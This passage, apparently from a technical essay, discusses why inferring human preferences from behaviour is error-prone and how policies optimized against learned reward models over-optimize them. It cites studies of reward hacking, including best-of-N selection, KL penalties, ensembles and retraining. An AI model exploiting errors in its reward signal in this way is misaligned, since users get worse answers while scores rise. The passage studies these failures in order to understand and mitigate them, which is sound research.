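A wrong β does less harm in the first row than it did above because the first row assumes unlimited data. A person with β = 0.5 steps towards the café 62% of the time. With unlimited data, an observer who assumes β = 2 infers that the step is worth 0.25 more than the alternative, when it is worth 1 more. The observer still ranks the two options correctly and gets only the scale wrong. With a few steps and a prior, the same mistake changes the posterior and can reverse the best guess. The scale would also matter to a system that weighed one person's reward against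 another's.

The discount factor is more dangerous because very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and considers a reward function that adds 900 on entering the café and subtracts 1,000 one step later. The delayed loss counts as 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, so the two changes cancel and the person's behaviour gives no evidence against them. If the correct factor is 0.91, the loss counts as 910 and the net effect is −10. A system that planned with this reward and the correct factor would avoid the café, even though its real value to the person was 1.

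*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a tiny error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. It measures the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach 0.5, at which point they are nearly unrelated. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would do only slight damage.

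Skalse and Abate also criticize squared distance between rewards, the measure that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan used, because it can be tiny even when the rewards rank every policy in opposite orders. This happens, for example, when one reward makes the café worth 0.001 and the other −0.001. But their own measure doesn't account for how strong a preference is, so reversing a very weak preference counts as the largest possible error, even though a person who hardly cares where they go loses little when a system gets their preference wrong.

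These theorems describe worst cases. A prior that favoured modest rewards would make hidden rewards of 900 and −1,000 very unlikely, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results. The one-number rewards in the earlier experiments were a severe restriction of this kind, which probably helps explain why errors grew so slowly there.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from biases

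Inferring the model of behaviour from the same data as the reward can't solve the problem without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into behaviour and so contains all the person's biases. The observer knows the person's behaviour in every situation and looks for pairs with p(R) equal to that behaviour.

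Any reward belongs to such a pair, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour regardless. Someone who always walks to the café might:

- want the café and plan well,
- want to avoid the café and always choose the worst option for themselves,
- want nothing and walk there by habit, or
- value each step for its own sake, with no interest in where it leads.

All four make the same predictions, so watching the person in more towns wouldn't help. Acting cautiously can't protect a system either, because whatever it does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

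Scientists usually choose between equally good explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Given any planner and reward that explain the behaviour, a few extra lines of code can run the planner, record what it does, and create a new planner that repeats this behaviour whatever the reward. The habit explanation is therefore always close to the simplest. It also takes only a few lines to reverse the sign of the reward in a correct explanation and have the planner reverse it back, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

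A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last step is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a programming language that can express basic operations briefly. The first result, that behaviour is compatible with any reward, doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language.

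### Adding what behaviour leaves out

People often agree in their judgements of one another's goals and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observed behaviour alone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that someone who knew a person's behaviour and planner could work out the reward. The replies to the theorem all supply some information about the planner.

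One source is labelled data from people pursuing known goals. Shah and colleagues used such data to learn simulated biases, and Ghosal and colleagues used it to fit β.

Weak assumptions are another source of error. Shah and colleagues' second algorithm assumed only that people are close to optimal. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, instead listed the possible departures from rationality, including false beliefs and a tendency to overweight the near future, and inferred them jointly with the person's preferences. A few actions often fit several explanations, and the posterior then covered the range that human judges gave.

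Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, show how much such a list can matter. In their example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that allows only for random mistakes assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does it, the model treats the whole sequence as noise and returns almost to its prior. A model that also allows for overweighting the near future never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

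Wrong assumptions about a person's beliefs also cause errors. In another of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed would conclude that they wanted a walk.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) apply the same idea to people who rate AI systems. In an earlier experiment, raters watching a simulated robot sometimes approved because its hand seemed to grasp a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. If researchers know what the raters believed, they can interpret the approval as approval of grasping.

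Lang and Forré represent a belief as a list of features and a rating as the sum of each feature's believed strength times its value to the rater. Suppose a rater always believes that "near the ball" and "grasped" occur together, and gives a score of 1 when they do. Any two values for these features that sum to 1 would fit that score. If the rater also gives 0 to a video that they believe shows only "near the ball", then being near the ball must be worth 0 and grasping it must be worth 1. In general, the ambiguity disappears when raters' beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

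Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader belief model is enough if it can represent everything the true model could and still leaves no ambiguity. They propose building this broader model from the internal features of large AI models, but they haven't tested this. Their result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because the belief model is itself an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour.

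### One reward for people who differ

Reward models usually also assume, falsely, that everyone chooses according to the same reward function. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood.

In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of customers gain 1 unit of utility from other content and none from the grant information, while 20% gain 10 units from the grant information and none from the other content. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units from the grant information and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from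 the other content. But 80% of customers choose the other content, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it higher by log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39.

With more than two answers, the result isn't simply majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model ranks each answer by its Borda count, the average probability that it beats the other answers. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

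| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, it would rank A first.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, random pairs of answers and a model that can assign any score to any answer. Therefore, a larger network, longer training or more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't change the ranking. The error comes from assuming one shared reward, and exact inference under that assumption gives the same result.

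Exact inference also can't supply missing evidence. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if each person always picks the answer they prefer, no method can reliably recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, because the choices don't show how much anyone gains. Recording who made each choice would reveal the two groups of customers, but it wouldn't show that one group gains ten times as much as the other.

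Their method helps to detect the problem. It gives each answer a distribution of scores and calculates r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains. r² was 0.89 on helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 when they mixed the two without labels. The two unmixed values differ by 0.12, so a low r² is informative mainly in comparison with a similar dataset.

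### Finding the source of an error

To identify the source of an error, researchers can change one part of the system at a time and hold the rest fixed. They need test cases with known goals, because a wrong model can predict behaviour perfectly. The last column applies each test to the walker who took three steps east:

| Source of error | Hold fixed | Change | Probability of the café |
|---|---|---|---|
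| Amortization | Evidence, model of behaviour, family of distributions | Replace the encoder's answer with one optimized for this case | 0.90 → 0.998 |
| Approximation | Evidence, model of behaviour | Replace the optimized answer with the exact posterior, or a long sampling run | 0.998 → 0.998 |
| Misspecification | Evidence, exact inference | Replace β = 2 with a value fitted to people with known goals | 0.998 → 0.82 |
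| Missing evidence | Corrected model, exact inference | Observe ten steps east instead of three | 0.82 → 0.993 |

The first two tests should measure distance from the assumed model's posterior, not from the true goal. One walker isn't enough to test for misspecification, so researchers should collect many cases in which exact inference gives the café a probability of 0.998 and count how many of those walkers were going there. If only 82% were, the model is overconfident.

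Misspecification and missing evidence can look alike when data are scarce, but more evidence usually separates them. As evidence accumulates, the posterior narrows around the true goal if the model is correct, but can narrow around the wrong one if it isn't, as happened during Alice's first six days. Simulated people who follow the assumed model exactly are a useful control. If the system infers their goals well but real people's goals badly, the inference is probably sound and the model of behaviour is the likelier cause, provided the two groups have similar goals and give similar evidence.

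An ordinary reward model has no encoder that reads a person's evidence, so the first two tests don't apply. Researchers can instead retrain it on the same comparisons with the rater's group as an extra input. If it then predicts each group's choices better, the original model was averaging over people with different preferences. If it doesn't, the groups may agree, or the recorded categories may miss the differences that matter. Asking the same raters to judge more pairs would help distinguish these two explanations, since raters who consistently disagree with each other have different preferences, and raters who often contradict themselves are mostly adding noise.

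## What happens when a system is optimized against the inferred reward?

Most of the accuracy tests so far evaluate a reward model on answers that somebody else selected. In use, a system searches for answers that the reward model scores highly. It may write many answers and keep the one with the top score (best-of-N selection), or train a language model to produce high-scoring answers. Both methods favour answers whose scores are too high, so a few large errors can do more damage than many small ones.

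### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose a language model writes 100 responses that are equally valuable to a user, and a reward model scores each one with a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.33. The largest of the 100 errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the top score overstates the value of its response by about 0.83 on average.

Now suppose that 90 of the scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten have errors with a standard deviation of 1.0. The mean squared error is the same as before:

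(90 × 0.1² + 10 × 1.0²) / 100 = 0.109 = 0.33².

But the top score now overstates its response by about 1.54, and the winner comes from the ten more than 99% of the time.

Decision theorists call this overstatement the optimizer's curse. Auctions have a similar problem, and *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. The overstatement is smaller when the options really differ in worth. By a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), if the true worth of the 100 responses had a standard deviation of 1 and each error had a standard deviation of 0.33, the winner would appear 2.64 better than average but would really be 2.38 better.

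Scoring errors don't harm the user when all the responses are equally good, but they do when the inaccurately scored responses are also worse. Suppose the ten inaccurately scored responses are each worth 1 less than the others. With equal errors of 0.33, best-of-100 almost never picks one of the ten. With the uneven errors, it picks one about 67% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. This rate rises with the number of responses searched, from about 13% for ten responses, one of them inaccurately scored, to nearly 100% for a thousand, a hundred of them inaccurately scored.

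*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If the scorer's errors are bell-shaped but vary most for poor responses, selecting strongly enough by score can do worse than picking at random. In one simulation, true quality fell with more search even though the scorer ranked responses with 83% accuracy.

If a reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the highest-scoring answer stays the same, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Only errors that differ between answers can mislead the search. A shared network with limited capacity could make such errors on rare inputs. The false optima in Supervised Reward Inference similarly misled a robot's policy, though missing data may have caused them.

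### Measuring over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the foundational empirical study of this question. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

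The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. The gold score followed

best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d),

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α / (2β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

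Larger proxies had smaller values of β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. Independent, normally distributed noise of constant size can't explain the fall in their data, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

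Newer models still show the effect. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), a baseline's proxy score kept climbing during reinforcement learning while its gold score rose slowly and then declined. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The learned reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, an outside benchmark. Stopping early, at step 150, gave a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9%, up from 59.4% before training.

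Over-optimization isn't inevitable, however. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on public data from 2024, with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. One reward model picked correct programs most often when choosing between two, and 5.9 percentage points less often when choosing among 32. For three others, the top-scoring program of 32 was correct 8 to 17 points less often than one picked at random. Over-optimization could still occur in the other combinations with more than 32 responses.

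Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M). If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only a quarter. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

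None of these studies isolates amortization as a cause. In the experiments with gold models, the proxy had less capacity than the gold model and was trained on a finite sample of comparisons, and optimization produced answers unlike those in its training data. A larger proxy may do better because it compresses less or because it generalizes better from the same data. Gui and colleagues identify where selection fails but don't establish the cause.

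Researchers could isolate the effect of amortization by extending the test proposed earlier for *UF-P-4*. They would choose the best of N answers twice, once with the encoder's vector for a user and once with the separately optimized vector. If the true reward peaked at a larger N or at a higher value with the optimized vector, the difference would come from amortization.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages several reward models in the hope that their errors cancel. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five on summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when the selection was made by an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% when the ensemble's members were also pretrained separately.

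Errors shared by all the ensemble's members survived. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were in list format, but after training against the ensemble, the language model used lists in roughly half of its answers. Its summaries doubled in length. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that a large enough ensemble leads to the same performance as the true reward if the errors are unbiased. Shared errors like these break that condition.

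Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured how much independent information an ensemble contains. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges would. Their four judges counted as about 1.5, which implies a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1.8. In the example with ten badly scored responses, four such judges would reduce the overstatement from 1.54 to 1.26, whereas four independent judges would reduce it to 0.77.

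Encoders with the same limited capacity are likely to share errors. If the recipe app trained five copies of its one-weight encoder, all five would learn the same weight and be wrong about the same users. If the gap came from unlucky starting weights instead, the copies would make different errors, and averaging their outputs would help.

### Uncertainty penalties

A more conservative system lowers the score of any answer whose reward is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes two common ways to do this: taking the lowest score in an ensemble, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

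Accurate uncertainty estimates would be a strong defence. In the example where the ten badly scored responses are also worse, subtracting two standard deviations from each score reduces the chance of picking one of them from 67% to about 1%. But if the system assigns the same uncertainty to every score, it subtracts the same amount from each and still picks a bad response 67% of the time. The penalty also disadvantages people with unusual tastes when the answers they would like best have uncertain scores.

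Disagreement among the judges in an ensemble is a poor guide to errors they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect such errors, since an answer that every judge overrates by 1 gets the same scores as an answer that is really 1 better. They also compared ways of combining the scores of five judges to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 mathematics problems. The judges picked a correct attempt for 13 problems with an uncertainty penalty and 12 with a plain average. The model that wrote the attempts was very weak, so this is a limited test.

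*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that measured uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be, which is false when every model confidently makes the same mistake. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists an alternative in which the reward model outputs a variance for each answer. This could capture errors that depend on the input, but the variance comes from the same network as the reward and may be least accurate for the same unusual answers. A training penalty on confidence, such as Hong and colleagues' KL term, can stop scores from becoming extreme but doesn't identify which scores are wrong.

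### Limits on how far the model moves

RLHF uses a KL penalty with weight λ to limit how far a model moves from its starting point. At the ideal end point of training, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(score / λ). An answer whose score is too high by 1 therefore becomes 2.7 times too likely relative to the others when λ = 1, and 55 times when λ = 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general bound on the resulting loss, and this bound grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ.

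Suppose that 10% of a model's possible responses are worth 1 less than the rest, as in the earlier example. The table shows how often the trained model would produce one of them:

| Penalty weight λ | Every error 0.33 | Errors of 1.0 for the worse responses, 0.1 for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 85% |

When a reward model's errors are uneven, a little optimization helps, but more is disastrous. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents the disaster, but it also loses improvements where the scores are accurate, because it applies equally whether the scores are accurate or not. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like stopping optimization early. It didn't raise the gold score that a model could reach at a given distance from its starting point, although they warn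 that this result may depend on their training settings.

Aouad and colleagues suggest limiting the KL divergence to about log(p × M), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a typical prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limit is 8 nats, about the divergence produced by picking the best of 8,000 responses. However, p comes from a simplified theory and is hard to measure, and the rule sets one average limit for every kind of answer.

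### Retraining on the model's own outputs

Developers can also collect new judgements of the optimized model's current answers and retrain the reward model on them. This deals with input-dependent error more directly, because the new labels cover the answers the search found. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. People comparing needlessly apologetic answers with better ones would supply the missing evidence, even if every model in an ensemble had the same flaw.

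Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds should add β × d × log k to the final gold score. Four rounds would add 1.39 × βd, and another four would add only 0.69 × βd. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds with small models, collecting comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones.

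Retraining can't remove an error that comes from the network's limited capacity. It changes the mix of training cases, so the network may improve on the answers the model now writes but get worse on others. If the raters misjudge an answer, retraining reinforces their mistake.

### Asking the person

A system can also ask what the person wants. Suppose that, for the prompt where 80% of people want a short answer and 20% want a long one, the wrong length reduces the answer's value to the user by 2. Always giving the short answer then leads to an average loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so a clear question is worth asking if the time and annoyance it causes the user amount to less than 0.4. A system that wrongly believes 97% want the short answer estimates the benefit of asking at only 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 and may not ask. Asking only when the estimate looks weak therefore misses confident errors, just as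 an uncertainty penalty does.

Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement has a poor record. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons this way did no better than choosing them at random. Asking some questions at random is therefore useful. If a system confidently misreads 1% of 10,000 requests, checking a random 500 would uncover about five of the 100 misreadings.

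Another option is to show the person the top-scoring answer next to a randomly chosen one. In the best-of-100 example, the top answer is bad 67% of the time. If the person chooses between the two according to the Bradley–Terry model, they end up with a bad answer just under a quarter of the time. The person's choice is evidence from outside the reward model, so it helps even when every judge in an ensemble shares the error.

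None of these studies tests whether asking questions protects against over-optimization. The closest measurement comes from ICRM, the reward model that takes example choices as input. Adding a second demonstration raised its accuracy on RM-Bench by 4.4 percentage points, over 40% of the gain from using 64, though results with so few demonstrations varied a lot between runs. The demonstrations were also random examples, not answers to questions about a weak estimate.

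### The case for a fast scorer

The most obvious reason to keep a reward model that scores each response in one pass is that it uses less compute. To evaluate a single proxy, Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, or about 1.05 million responses. A judge that wrote 32 critiques of each response would produce about 34 million critiques.

The extra computation doesn't always improve accuracy. On RM-Bench, the conventional one-pass reward model that Hong and colleagues tested came within 0.1 percentage points of a language model that wrote out its judgements. They also used the one-pass scores to train a small model on mathematics, which raised its accuracy on a standard test from 37.2% to 51.4%, compared with 50.4% when they trained it with an exact check of each answer. However, *GRAM-R²* (2025) reports that a reward model that reasons before scoring reduces the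 risk of over-optimization.

A fixed network also gives the same answer the same score every time, and usually gives similar answers similar scores. If the 100 responses in the first example formed ten groups of near-duplicates, and each group shared one error of standard deviation 0.33, the search would have only ten errors to choose from, and the overstatement would be 0.51 instead of 0.83. Fitting every score separately to a few noisy choices could bring back a hundred independent errors. But when similar answers get similar scores, a model in training can exploit an overrated group again and again.

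Developers can use the fast scorer to search and a slower method to choose among the finalists. In the example with ten worse responses, rescoring only the top ten of the hundred by a method with an error of 0.1 would reduce the chance of picking a bad one from 67% to almost zero. However, the slower method can't correct mistakes that it shares with the fast scorer, and even a refined estimate would share them if both methods relied on the same wrong model of how people choose.
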